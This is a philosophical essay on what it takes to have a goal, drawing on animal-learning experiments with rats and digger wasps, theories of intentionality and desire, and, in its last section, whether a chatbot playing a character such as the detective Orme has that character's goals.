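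But Anscombe also wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is *trying to get*", and a cat stalking a bird is trying to get it, even though the cat can't answer any questions. *Setiya on intentional action* (2009), a blog post, emphasizes that she was willing to attribute intentions to animals without language. The post contrasts her with the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who thinks that someone acts intentionally only if she believes that she is acting for a reason. Cats presumably have no such beliefs. Even if Setiya is right, his requirement is about acting intentionally, not about having a goal.

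Michael Bratman finds a similar gap between goals and intentions in his work on planning. Once Ada plans to be at the courthouse at noon, she stops asking whether to go, starts asking whether to take the bus, and turns down lunch across town. Merely wanting to go wouldn't settle any of this. In one of Bratman's examples, a man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that the machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but playing both improves his chances of hitting one. He can't sensibly plan to hit both, and he has no more reason to plan on hitting one than the other. Since he is still trying to hit each of them, Bratman concludes that people can aim at something without intending it.

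None of these four philosophers gives much reason to think that a creature must be able to assess its goals to have any. This ability matters for other things, such as whether we can blame the creature for what it does. The idea that having a goal requires means-end reasoning is harder to dismiss, and psychologists have found a way to test for such reasoning in animals that can't tell us their reasons.

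### A rat that goes off its food

If a hungry rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet, it looks as if the rat pressed the lever to get the pellet. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, describes a rival explanation, which goes back to Edward Thorndike's *Law of Effect*. According to Thorndike, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and whatever the animal did in it. The rat then presses when it sees the lever, much as a knee jerks when tapped, and needn't expect a pellet. We can't tell which explanation is right just by watching the rat press.

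Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two explanations with a test that psychologists now call *outcome devaluation*. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe how it worked:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain. They also got the other kind free, whatever they did.
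2. The experimenters took the lever away. They then made the rats feel ill after eating one of the two kinds, until the rats refused to eat it. For some rats this was the pellet they had worked for, and for the others it was the free one.
3. The experimenters put the lever back, but it no longer produced any food. They measured how much each rat pressed it.

The rats that had come to dislike the pellet they used to work for pressed the lever less than the rats that had come to dislike the free one. A second experiment, which mixed the two foods within each session instead of giving them on separate days, had the same result.

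Illness can't explain the difference, because the experimenters made both groups ill. Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards that the two groups disliked their respective pellets about equally. Most importantly, they gave no food in the last step. If pressing had still produced pellets, a rat that now found them disgusting could have learned on the spot to stop, as Thorndike would predict. But these rats had liked the last pellet they got by pressing the lever. To press less now, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings this pellet, and that this pellet is no longer worth having.

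Not all rats press a lever less once they dislike the food it delivers. Nelson describes a 1980 experiment in which Adams trained rats for five days to press a lever for pellets, then made them dislike the pellets. With no pellets being delivered, they still pressed as much as rats that liked them. They pressed less when the pellets came back, which showed that they did dislike them. Their pressing had apparently become a habit that the lever triggered whether or not they wanted the pellets.

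The difference seems to have had something to do with how the lever paid out. In the successful experiment, each press had a fixed chance of producing a pellet, which psychologists call a *ratio schedule*. Adams's earlier rats were on an *interval schedule*, on which a press works only once some time has passed since the last pellet. If a rat presses $B$ times a minute, Perez and Dickinson give the number of pellets it gets per minute, $Y$, as

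$$Y_{\text{ratio}} = nB \qquad\qquad Y_{\text{interval}} = \frac{B}{tB + a}$$

Here $n$ is the chance that a press produces a pellet, $t$ is the average wait between pellets, and $a$ depends on the details of the experiment. If one press in ten produces a pellet, a rat that goes from 20 presses a minute to 40 gets 4 pellets a minute instead of 2. On an interval schedule with $t$ and $a$ both set to 1, the same increase in pressing raises the rate from 0.95 pellets a minute to 0.98. A rat on the interval schedule therefore gets much less evidence that pressing makes a difference. Dickinson and colleagues compared the schedules again in 1983. Only the rats on the ratio schedule passed the test, even when the two schedules had the same chance that a press would produce a pellet or the same number of pellets per minute.

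Rats trained on an interval schedule can pass the test if they learn with two levers that produce different foods. Similarly, three- and four-year-olds learned two actions that each played a different video clip. Children who had been free to choose between the actions while learning later avoided the one for a clip they had grown tired of. Children who had only ever had one action available at a time chose the two equally often. So an animal or a child may fail the test because of how it learned that particular action, not because it can't have goals.

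### What the rat has to believe

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that we shouldn't explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires unless experiments show that the action comes from a rational interaction between the two. They think the rats meet this standard, because changing how much a rat wants the pellet changes how much it presses. A parallel test for belief is to change whether the action brings the outcome. Stephen Butterfill's *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* quotes Dickinson's later definition of a goal-directed action, which requires the animal to represent both the causal relation between action and outcome and the outcome's current value to it. Together, these representations must make sense of the action as a way of getting the goal. An animal that acts like this pursues pellets in the same way as Ada pursues fame, though with far less forethought.

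An animal can appear to be pursuing food and still fail the test for belief. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that had learned that a light signals food, and pecked at the light. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the light again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had suggested that an animal in such a situation might reasonably keep trying because it still gets food some of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon got food by *not* pecking, and that this success started it pecking again. Whatever the pigeon wanted, it doesn't seem to have pecked because it believed that pecking would bring food.

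Simple associations could also explain the rats' success. de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, claim that such associations can capture what we usually describe as acting on beliefs and desires. The lever might make the rat think of pressing, which makes it think of the pellet, which makes it think of being sick, and so it doesn't press. This needn't involve the idea that pressing *causes* pellets, just as people can think of pepper when they see salt without believing that salt produces pepper. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) object to the assumption that an animal knows about causes if its behaviour changes with its motivation. They think this skips the question of whether the animal understands itself as intervening in the world.

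This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the rat understands causes as Ada does, but it isn't clear that having a goal requires that much understanding. A child who presses a button on the remote to get cartoons may have no idea why it works, or even that there is a reason. If he stops pressing it when the cartoons no longer appear, and doesn't bother when he is sick of cartoons, we would still say he presses the button to get cartoons.

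Hurley defends this kind of limited reasoning in *Making sense of animals*. She argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons for doing particular things in particular contexts but can't use what they know in every other context. She requires, though, that the animal be able to make mistakes. The rats in the control group made one when they kept pressing the lever for pellets they still liked after it had stopped delivering them.

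### The wasp and the cricket

Insects are a harder case. The digger wasp *Sphex* paralyzes a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes in, apparently to check that all is well, then comes out and drags the cricket inside for her young to eat. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the usual account, an experimenter did this forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

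Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behavior that looks intelligent. The philosopher Peter Carruthers concluded that the wasp seems to have no conception of what the whole sequence is for. If he is right, the wasp may not even represent the outcome.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) looked up the original experiments and found that the evidence was much weaker than this. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repeats in 1879. But when he tried the trick on another colony of the same species, those wasps started pulling the cricket straight in, the first of them after two or three attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on three days, and she caught on after four to seven repeats. A popular science book of 1931 told the story of the forty repeats and mentioned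 the Peckhams' wasp immediately afterwards. The engineer Dean Wooldridge seems to have taken the story from that book, but he left out the Peckhams' wasp, and cognitive scientists got the story from him.

The largest test Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve went back into the burrow every time, ten broke the pattern and dragged the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

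Even the wasps that kept going back into the burrow may have benefited from doing so. Some species turn around inside so that they can grab the prey from the right side, and Brockmann thought that repeating the routine helps to stop prey from getting stuck. If someone needlessly called a surgeon out of the operating theatre forty times, she would have to scrub her hands again each time, and nobody would conclude that she didn't know what the scrubbing was for.

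On the other hand, a wasp that breaks the pattern may just have stopped responding to something that kept happening, without realizing anything. Gerard Baerends and his future wife found more interesting evidence in a smaller wasp that looks after several nests at once. She first inspects a nest without bringing any food, then brings more or fewer caterpillars depending on how many are left and how much the larva has grown. The Baerendses showed this by changing the number of caterpillars in an artificial nest. A single inspection could affect what she did for the rest of that day and even the next. So she apparently keeps a record of the nest while she is elsewhere, which a thermostat doesn't need to do. This makes it more plausible that she also has a representation of a well-fed larva, though a record of what is in the nest isn't itself one.

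There is less evidence of means-end reasoning. Walter Teschner watched a wasp, number 91, whose caterpillar kept sliding down a sandy slope while she turned around at the nest. After six failures, she gripped the caterpillar by the middle, dragged it to just above the hole, held it back with her legs as she turned, and pulled it in.

Wasp 91 may have changed her grip because she took the new one to help, which is the more natural reading, or she may have been struggling and got lucky. Bennett (1990) warns in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* that we can't interpret a single episode like this and need to know how an animal responds to a whole class of situations. In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett (1991) explains that behavior shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. We could get better evidence by doing for wasps what Adams and Dickinson did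 for rats. We would have to put a wasp off caterpillars without teaching her anything new about dragging them, and then see whether she still dragged them to the nest.

### Doing things without thinking about them

Someone might object that even people rarely reason about what they do. Ada can drive to the courthouse, changing gear and turning left at the bank, while thinking only about which coat to wear. If a goal required means-end reasoning, most of what she does on the way would seem to have no goal.

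But doing something because one takes it to lead somewhere doesn't require deliberation. The rats presumably didn't deliberate. If Ada hears on the radio that the television crew has gone to another town, she'll turn the car round, perhaps without pausing to think. Her left turn at the bank depended on her taking it to lead to the cameras, even though she wasn't thinking about that when she made it.

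People also do things that don't depend on their goals in this way. Nelson quotes a man who meant to get his car out, but as he passed through the back porch, put on his boots and gardening jacket as if to work in the garden. Gardening wasn't his goal, and putting on his boots didn't help him get the car out. A rat that presses a lever out of habit may still want food, but it isn't pressing in order to get it. Habits therefore show that we can act without acting for a goal, but not that something incapable of means-end reasoning can have one.

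A newborn cries when she is hungry, but probably not because she thinks crying will bring milk. Her parents will still say that she wants milk, but they are less likely to say that she is *trying* to get it until she is a bit older, when she cries, stops to see if anyone is coming, and starts again. If the early crying counts as wanting, she seems to want milk without yet having a goal in the sense that Ada has one.

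Butterfill argues in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that no single model covers all purposive action. So perhaps some creatures, which might include the wasp, have goals just because they represent an outcome and this representation guides what they do. But then the thermostat may have goals too, because its dial roughly represents an outcome and guides what it does. Yet once we know that the thermostat would run an air conditioner all night in a freezing room if it were wired to one, it's hard to keep saying that it was literally trying to warm the room.

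People react to the *Sphex* story in much the same way. At first they think the wasp is providing for her young, but they change their minds when they hear about the forty repeats. Keijzer suggests that the story is so catchy partly because people automatically sort things into agents and non-agents. The story is misleading about wasps, but people's reaction to it is some evidence about the concept of a goal. We seem to stop thinking that something is trying to bring about an outcome when we learn that it would act the same way whether or not doing so helped. Block's list machine has the same defect, since when it types a line, it is never because it expects that line to lead to fame.

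Having a goal therefore still seems to require means-end reasoning, but only in a modest form. A thing with a goal must be able to do at least some things because it expects them to lead to the outcome, so it must represent the outcome in some way. It needn't deliberate, understand why its methods work, or ask whether the outcome is worth having. It can also choose methods badly, as long as its choices depend to some extent on what it expects the methods to achieve.

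This argument is weakest where it relies on people's reactions. Hofstadter contrasted being sphexish with how we think of ourselves when we talk about our own consciousness. So people may stop thinking the wasp has a goal because she no longer seems aware of anything, rather than because she seems unable to change her methods.

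## Does having a goal require experience?

Suppose explorers find an animal that builds dams. If a dam leaks, it tries to plug the gap with clay, and if the clay washes away, it tries stones. If the stones don't hold either, it stops collecting them, and when its pond is deep enough, it stops building. It does these things because it expects them to produce a deep pond, so it meets the modest requirement of means-end reasoning. But suppose it has no experiences, so it feels nothing when it gets wet or when a flood destroys its dam. Some people would say the animal has a goal, and others would say it only has something that works like one.

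"Goals require experience" could mean any of three things:

- Someone has a goal only while she feels it.
- Only something capable of experience can have a goal, though it needn't be experiencing anything at the moment.
- A goal matters morally only if its bearer is capable of experience.

Ada still wants fame while she is in dreamless sleep, so she doesn't have to feel a goal to have it. But she is capable of experience even then. In *Mental Reality*, Strawson counts something as an experiencing being if its current state makes it capable of experience, given the right stimulation, and this definition is meant to include sleepers. He admits that it leaves open what stimulation to allow. An alarm clock would be enough for Ada, but a surgeon would have to build new parts into the dam-builder's brain, so it isn't capable of experience now.

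The example of sleep doesn't settle the moral claim either. Someone can think the dam-builder has a goal and still see nothing wrong with draining its pond. The moral claim requires only a capacity for experience, so it is less demanding than the Experience Requirement on harm. A man whose friends secretly betray him has that capacity even if the betrayal never affects his experience.

### Being about a pond

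To have a deep pond as its goal, the dam-builder needs some state that is *about* a pond. Several philosophers think nothing can be about anything without some connection to experience.

Strawson accepts that a man called Louis can be in dreamless sleep and still intend to go to Paris next week. But he is drawn to the view that nothing in Louis's brain is about Paris while he sleeps. He compares the sleeping brain to a CD of a Beethoven quartet. The disc is a recording of the quartet even when it sits on the shelf and no music is playing. The same disc would produce a light show in a machine that turned its patterns into colored lights. It counts as a recording of the quartet because of what we hear when we play it. Similarly, Louis counts as intending to go to Paris because of the conscious thoughts his brain produces when he is awake.

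The dam-builder would then be like a disc that no machine could turn into music. Something in its brain sends it to fetch clay, but on this view nothing in it is about clay or ponds. Strawson acknowledges that he is describing an intuition, not arguing for it.

Searle (1990) argues in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* for the *connection principle*, which says that an unconscious state is about something only if it could in principle become conscious. He means being about something in its own right, unlike a map, which is about Paris because people use it to get around Paris.

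The argument depends on how states represent things, which he calls their *aspectual shape*. Suppose that the man who lives above Ada is, unknown to her, the editor of the *Gazette*. Ada wants to meet the editor, but she has no wish to meet the man upstairs. Her desire is about one man, and it represents him in one way and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) offers a simplified reconstruction of what follows from this:

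1. Every state that is about something has an aspectual shape.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, have an aspectual shape.
3. So every state that is about something is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

Ada's desire for fame meets the condition even while she is asleep, since she is disposed to have conscious thoughts about fame when she wakes up, but none of the dam-builder's states meet it.

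The second step is the doubtful one. Searle thinks that no facts about nerve cells or behavior could determine whether a state represents someone as the editor or as the man upstairs. But suppose the dam-builder is searching for the kind of clay that holds, and the wall of its burrow is made of that clay. It passes the wall every day and keeps searching. Then a lump of the wall falls on a leak and plugs it, and from that day the dam-builder digs its clay out of the wall. The natural explanation is that it had been looking for clay that holds, without representing the wall as made of such clay. This explanation doesn't require the dam-builder to feel anything. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick objects that Searle has built consciousness into the notion of aspectual shape, and that the argument fails on a less loaded understanding of it.

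Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that it's hard to say what the principle means. Searle must mean that each unconscious state could itself have been conscious. On a weaker reading, for every unconscious thought, some *other* thought with the same content could be conscious. That wouldn't rule out theories on which people unconsciously follow rules of grammar, as Searle wants to do, because linguists who hold such theories think consciously about those same rules.

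Fodor and Lepore reply that becoming conscious may change what a state does so much that it is no longer the same state. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, your guesses are more likely than chance to have the right first letter and number of syllables, so something in you seems to represent the word. On a standard explanation, that representation is active but below the threshold for consciousness, and it behaves quite differently once it crosses the threshold. Perhaps that state could never have been conscious.

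This is a good objection to a principle about individual states. But someone with a word on the tip of his tongue is conscious of plenty of other things, so his case doesn't support the claim that the dam-builder has a goal. Fodor and Lepore call a creature with states that are about things but no capacity for consciousness an *intentional zombie*, and they find it plausible at first sight that there can't be any. They object that Searle never explains why not, and that nothing he says rules out that being about something depends on the humidity or the time of day.

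### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

One explanation is that all aboutness comes from experience. Nobody could have the experience of seeing a red cube without something seeming red and cubic. It is much less clear why a brain cell should be about rabbits just because rabbits reliably set it off. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts, which set off the cell too. According to this argument, a Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth still couldn't tell whether we were thinking about rabbits or rabbit parts, but we can tell because the two thoughts feel different.

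The dam-builder has the same problem. Its behavior fits the goal of having a deep pond, but also the goal of having a lot of water pressing against a dam. If nothing but experience could settle which goal it has, then it doesn't determinately have either.

Opponents can question whether thinking about rabbits has a feeling of its own. They can also point out that if experience settles what all the physical facts together leave open, then experience must be something beyond the physical facts, which many philosophers won't accept. And a goal doesn't have to be perfectly determinate, since Ada's goal of fame is vague too.

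This view also may not exclude the dam-builder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the main version as the claim that every *actual* state that is about something either consists in experience or gets its content at least partly from experience. That could be true of every animal we know of and still allow for merely possible creatures whose states are about things without depending on experience.

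Defenders also disagree about how unfelt states get their content. Searle says unfelt states are dispositions to have felt ones, and others say that the right connections to felt states are enough. Uriah Kriegel thinks their content depends on how an ideally rational interpreter, who need not exist, would interpret them, and that it is the interpreter's experiences that matter. But if the experience can be in someone else's mind, it isn't obvious why the dam-builder would need any of its own.

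A few philosophers hold the strongest version of this view, that only experiences are about anything. It easily rules out goals for the dam-builder, but it also implies that nothing in Ada is about fame while she sleeps.

### What a rat learns by eating

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine came to a similar conclusion about experience from experiments on rats. In 1992 Balleine found that a rat that presses a lever for pellets doesn't press more as soon as it gets hungry, even though food is more useful to a hungry animal than to a full one. He trained rats to press for pellets when they were either full or hungry, then tested them in the other state with a lever that no longer produced anything. Before the test, he let some of them eat the pellets in that other state without pressing for them.

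| State during training | Had eaten the pellets in the other state? | State during the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No | Hungry | Pressed no more than rats that were still full |
| Full | Yes | Hungry | Pressed more |
| Hungry | No | Full | Pressed about as much as rats that were still hungry |
| Hungry | Yes | Full | Pressed less |

So hunger alone didn't make the pellets more worth working for. The rats first had to find out, while hungry, what the pellets were like, which Dickinson and Balleine call *incentive learning*.

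They had found the same thing with illness. They made rats ill once, just after the rats had learned to press a lever for a sugar solution. Afterwards the rats pressed as much as ever, unless they had tasted the solution again. (In the outcome devaluation experiment, the rats had fallen ill several times, so they had already had a chance to find out that they no longer liked the pellets.) Dickinson tells a similar story about himself. On holiday in Sicily he ate some watermelon, and that night he was sick after drinking too much wine. The next day he went looking for more watermelon, and didn't discover that he couldn't stand it until he took a bite.

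Dickinson and Balleine think feelings connect an animal's bodily needs to its plans. The part of the rat that plans has no direct access to what the body needs or what has poisoned it. When the rat tastes the solution and feels sick, it learns the solution isn't worth pursuing. In a later experiment, rats came to associate two foods with illness and then tasted one of them again after a dose of ondansetron, a drug that reduces nausea. They later worked harder for that food than for the other. So to learn that a food isn't worth pursuing, the rat has to react badly when it tastes the food again.

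The experiments show that rats learn the value of a food from how their bodies react to it, but not that the rats feel the reaction. So they don't show that a creature needs feelings to value things or have goals. Ondansetron blocks certain receptors for serotonin, which would interfere with the learning whether or not those receptors produce a feeling. A machine could work in the same way, with a sensor that detects a poison and lowers the stored value of whatever the machine has just swallowed. Dickinson and Balleine may well be right about what feelings do in animals that have them, but that doesn't rule out something else doing the same job in the dam-builder.

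### Desire as a reward signal

Timothy Schroeder has a theory of desire on which a signal that nobody need feel does the essential work. In *Three Faces of Desire*, which came out in 2004, he says that we associate desire with being moved to act, with pleasure, and with reward. He thinks that only reward is essential. On his account, Ada wants fame for its own sake if her brain treats fame as a reward, meaning that when she perceives or thinks that she is becoming famous, this tends to produce a particular learning signal. In human beings, cells that release dopamine carry the signal. Put simply, it is

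$$\delta = r - \hat{r}$$

where $r$ is the reward Ada takes herself to be getting and $\hat{r}$ is the reward she expected. To make up some numbers, suppose she expects a line on page nine, worth 1, and finds herself on the front page, worth 5. The signal is then 4, and it strengthens the tendencies that led her to do whatever she had just been doing. If she gets exactly what she expected, the signal is 0 and she learns nothing.

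Schroeder holds that pleasure is normally a sign that our desires are being satisfied better than we expected. It is an effect of having desires, so a creature could have desires without it. In his view, the dam-builder wants a pond if representing a pond produces the right signal in its brain.

Critics object that we can imagine someone who wants things but can't learn in this way. Suppose an injury destroys Ada's ability to learn from rewards, but she goes on phoning editors and is still thrilled to see her name in print. It would be strange to say that she no longer wants to be famous. Schroeder can reply that he is describing what desire turns out to be, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. We can imagine water being something else, but it is still H₂O.

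This is a reasonable way to defend a theory of what happens in people who want things, but we can't learn much from it about the dam-builder. Wanting, dopamine and feeling have occurred together in every person anyone has met, so someone who thinks that desire requires feeling can also claim to have identified what people were talking about all along. Schroeder gives a detailed account of wanting that leaves feeling out, and the two sides disagree about whether it therefore leaves out something essential.

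### Trying hard without knowing it

If people can pursue goals without being conscious of them, experience may seem even less important. In 2001 John Bargh and his colleagues reported five experiments that seemed to show that they can. In one, students did a word-search puzzle that contained either words like "win" and "strive" or neutral words. Those who had searched for the achievement words then found more words in later puzzles. In another experiment, students who had seen achievement words were more likely to go on working after a voice on the intercom told them to stop. Bargh and colleagues concluded that the words had given the students a goal of doing well, and that the students pursued it without knowing they had it.

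These results haven't held up well in direct replications. In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues repeated the word-search experiment with 98 people and found no effect. If anything, the people who had seen the achievement words did slightly worse. They tried again with 66 people, adding a five-minute delay that had strengthened the effect in the original study, and again found no effect. But in 2016 Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined 133 studies of how such words affect behavior. They found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation, and concluded that publication bias could explain only a little of it. So such words may have a small effect on behavior, but the word-search result is doubtful.

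Some everyday examples don't depend on priming. Strawson describes someone who is stuck on a problem, goes on holiday, and swims and walks all day without thinking about it. When he comes back, he sees how to solve it. It is natural to say that something in him was still working on the problem while he swam. This example goes further than the case of sleep, because the goal seems to have been active rather than merely dormant.

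But the swimmer and the students were all conscious, and the students knew they were looking for words. At most, these cases show that someone can *pursue* a goal without feeling it at the time, which is consistent with the view that only conscious beings have goals.

### The Weather Watchers

Strawson also imagined creatures that are the reverse of the dam-builder. His Weather Watchers are "rooted to the ground, profoundly interested in the local weather". They have sensations, beliefs and desires, but they can't behave in any way and have no disposition to. According to the blog Atheist Ethicist (2018), which quotes the passage, the case is meant to show that a creature can have desires without being disposed to behave in any way. It certainly seems that a Weather Watcher could long for rain and be delighted when it came.

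Someone who thinks desires are dispositions to act could reply that a Weather Watcher *would* make it rain if it had arms and a way of reaching the clouds. Milligan warns against this kind of reply in *Whimsical Desires*. If being disposed to bring something about only means that one would do it if able, then everyone who wants something automatically has the disposition, and the theory becomes uninformative.

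In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees that the Weather Watchers show that wanting isn't a disposition to act. But he finds hardly any argument for Strawson's further claim that wanting is essentially connected to pleasure and displeasure. The Weather Watchers don't support this claim, because showing that something can want without acting doesn't show that wanting requires feeling.

Weather Watchers do help with the question of whether experience is enough for a goal. A Weather Watcher wishes for rain, but rain isn't its goal, because it isn't trying, or set, to bring rain about.

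A Weather Watcher might have other goals, though. Strawson seems to mean by "behavior" the kind that others can observe, and a Weather Watcher can still think. It might try to work out whether red evenings bring rain, recall the last ten red evenings, decide that the theory is wrong, and consider wind direction instead. Predicting the weather would then be its goal. But it has this goal because it can do something, if only in thought, that it expects to help. A Weather Watcher that only felt things, however intensely, would have no goals.

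### Draining the pond

If a farmer drained the dam-builder's pond, would that be bad for the dam-builder? In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Feinberg (1974) asks what something must be like for anything to be good or bad for it. A wilderness or the Taj Mahal can be valuable to us, but he thinks neither has interests of its own, because interests are made from wishes, urges or aims, and neither has any.

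This doesn't necessarily exclude the dam-builder, because Feinberg's list of what interests can be made from includes "unconscious drives, aims, and goals". The list also includes a direction of growth, which trees have, but he denies that trees have interests because he thinks desires and aims presuppose something like belief. He compares a tree's need for water to a car's need for oil. If a creature came into existence already "wound up" to pursue something but had no beliefs, he wouldn't say that it desired anything.

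The dam-builder has something like beliefs, since it expected the clay to hold. So by the requirement Feinberg states explicitly, it could have interests. But he also says that trees can't know satisfaction or frustration, pleasure or pain, and that this is why nobody can be kind or cruel to them. The dam-builder can find out that its pond has gone, but it can't suffer from the loss. Feinberg doesn't say what he would think of a creature that has aims and beliefs but no feelings.

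Many people will think that the farmer does nothing wrong to the dam-builder, though they would probably change their minds if they learned that it felt distress. These judgments don't show that the dam-builder has no goal, because people can consistently say that it was trying to make the pond and that this doesn't matter. A villain's goal of poisoning a town is still his goal even if nobody has any reason to help him.

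### A word or a fact?

Someone who thinks that goals require experience has to say that the dam-builder isn't trying to make a pond. She then needs another way to explain why it stopped collecting stones, and her explanation will be very much like the one she would give for a beaver. Strawson accepts something like this, saying that everything that matters causally about content can be present without consciousness.

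He supports the restriction with the example of a machine that gives kind answers to personal questions. We wouldn't call the machine kind, because there is nobody there to care about us. He suggests we could also say that a machine without experience doesn't really play chess, though he admits this is less obvious. Having a goal seems closer to playing chess than to being kind. We call people kind partly because of how they feel about others, but someone can try to open a jar without feeling anything about it.

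Anyone who thinks that goals don't require experience has to accept that the dam-builder can try, fail and try again without caring at all, if caring is a feeling. This sounds odd because the people and animals we know usually care about what they are trying to get. "Want" can mean either trying to get something or yearning for it. The dam-builder wants a pond only in the first sense, and the Weather Watcher wants rain only in the second.

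Whether a creature feels anything is a question of fact, even if we could never answer it, but the two sides already agree that the dam-builder feels nothing. If they also agree that it represents ponds and expects clay to hold, it's hard to see what fact they still disagree about. One side uses "goal" for anything that plans like this, and the other only for planners that can feel. Strawson says much the same about "mental", since everyone can agree on the facts once they state them without that word.

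People who think a state can be about something only if its bearer can have experiences do disagree about a fact, because they deny that anything in the dam-builder represents a pond. They must then also deny that it expects clay to hold. On their view, nothing can plan unless it can have experiences, and the explorers have found an animal that only moves as if it were planning. If they're right, anything that reasons about means and ends can have experiences, so the concept of a goal doesn't need experience as a separate requirement.

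## When a language model plays a character, does anything have the character's goals?

Suppose someone who has read the novel asks a chatbot to play Orme. She types that he has just found a body in an alley, and the chatbot replies that he's phoning the *Gazette* before he calls the police. She asks why, and it answers in Orme's voice that he has to be first on the scene to become famous. The novelist didn't write these lines, and the program that wrote them isn't a detective. Does anything in this exchange want to be famous?

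Chatbots play characters even when nobody asks them to. By default, they write as a helpful assistant who seems to want to fix your code or improve your cover letter. A language model's *character* is the person-like speaker its text presents, with apparent traits and aims. Orme in the chat window is one character, and the default speaker, which researchers often call the Assistant, is another.

### From predicting text to playing a part

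A language model works out what is likely to come next in a text. If the text so far is $w_1 \dots w_n$, the model gives every candidate for the next word a probability

$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$$

A program picks one of the candidates at random, according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. (The units are really *tokens*, which can be parts of words or punctuation marks.)

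Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain how this produces a speaker. Whoever runs the chatbot starts the conversation with a hidden passage that introduces a dialogue with, say, a friendly and knowledgeable assistant. The most likely continuation is something such an assistant would say. If the user then asks for a detective who craves attention, different words become likely and the character changes. Companies also *fine-tune* their models, for example by training them on people's ratings of answers, so the Assistant's manner doesn't depend only on the hidden passage.

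The comparison with fiction became popular through *Simulators*, an essay that a writer called janus posted on an internet forum in September 2022. Janus compared models that had only learned to predict text with the laws of physics. The same laws govern a man pursuing something, another man trying to stop him, and a rock, but the laws don't want anything. Janus called the model a *simulator* and the characters in its text *simulacra*. On this view the model doesn't want what Orme wants, since it would just as readily write a rival who ruins him, or let him die unknown because that makes a better story. Janus added that a story also implies an author, whose intentions can differ from the characters'. So a model that plays Orme might be simulating a novelist too.

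Shanahan and colleagues took up the idea, but warned that a chatbot isn't like an actor who has studied a part. In the game of twenty questions, a human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot can agree to think of an object without choosing one, give answers that fit its earlier answers, and name something that fits them all when the other player gives up. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object. Shanahan and colleagues think that, similarly, many characters fit the conversation at any point, and the model hasn't settled on one. They concluded that the simulator has no goals of its own, and that a chatbot merely plays characters who have goals.

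They were writing about models before fine-tuning, and said it was unclear how well their picture fits fine-tuned models. They also mentioned that a chatbot could write its object down in notes hidden from the user. Many chatbots now write out some reasoning before they reply, so a current one might well choose an object and stick to it.

### A play without an author

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, applies Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe to conversations with chatbots. On many theories of language, words mean something only if somebody intends something by them or follows a convention in using them. Mallory thinks chatbots do neither, so their output is literally meaningless, but users play a game in which it has a meaning. Walton imagined cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story about three bears, which we could enjoy even though nobody wrote it.

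Mallory's main example is ELIZA, an early program by Joseph Weizenbaum. Playing a psychotherapist called DOCTOR, it mostly repeated what users typed and asked how that made them feel. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with DOCTOR she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusional thinking. Mallory replies that if she had really believed DOCTOR was a new kind of person, she would probably have worried about switching the computer off at night. In Mallory's view, she was more like someone who cries when a character dies in a play, and who might also not want a colleague watching.

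On this account, ELIZA was a prop and DOCTOR was a fictional character. DOCTOR wanted to hear about the secretary's family, but only in the game. Likewise, in the chat about the body in the alley, nothing really wants fame. The game can still be useful. Someone who asks her phone when the film starts will get to the cinema on time if the phone's answer matches the listings. Mallory compares this to using a pocket calculator, which doesn't know what numerals mean.

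Mallory seems right about the secretary, but it doesn't follow that chatbots have no goals. Meaning something by one's words takes more than having a goal. A cat stalking a bird is trying to catch it but doesn't mean anything by what it does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their output literal meaning. Even if they are right, a chatbot might be trying to bring something about by producing words that mean nothing to it.

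Mallory also argues that people who talk to chatbots either believe they are talking to an agent, which would be a mass delusion, or are playing make-believe. But a programmer who asks a chatbot to find a bug needn't do either. She can expect it to look in the right file without having any opinion about what is going on inside it.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has a different reason for thinking nobody is there. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote his 2025 paper. Birch points out that each step in a conversation is a separate event. A data center in Vancouver might handle one message, another in Virginia the next, and a third in Texas the one after. According to *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI*, he adds that the same processes may be producing millions of other characters for other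 users. In his view only the written record links the steps, so it is an illusion that one companion is present throughout. He compares this illusion to the way people see goals in Heider and Simmel's moving triangles.
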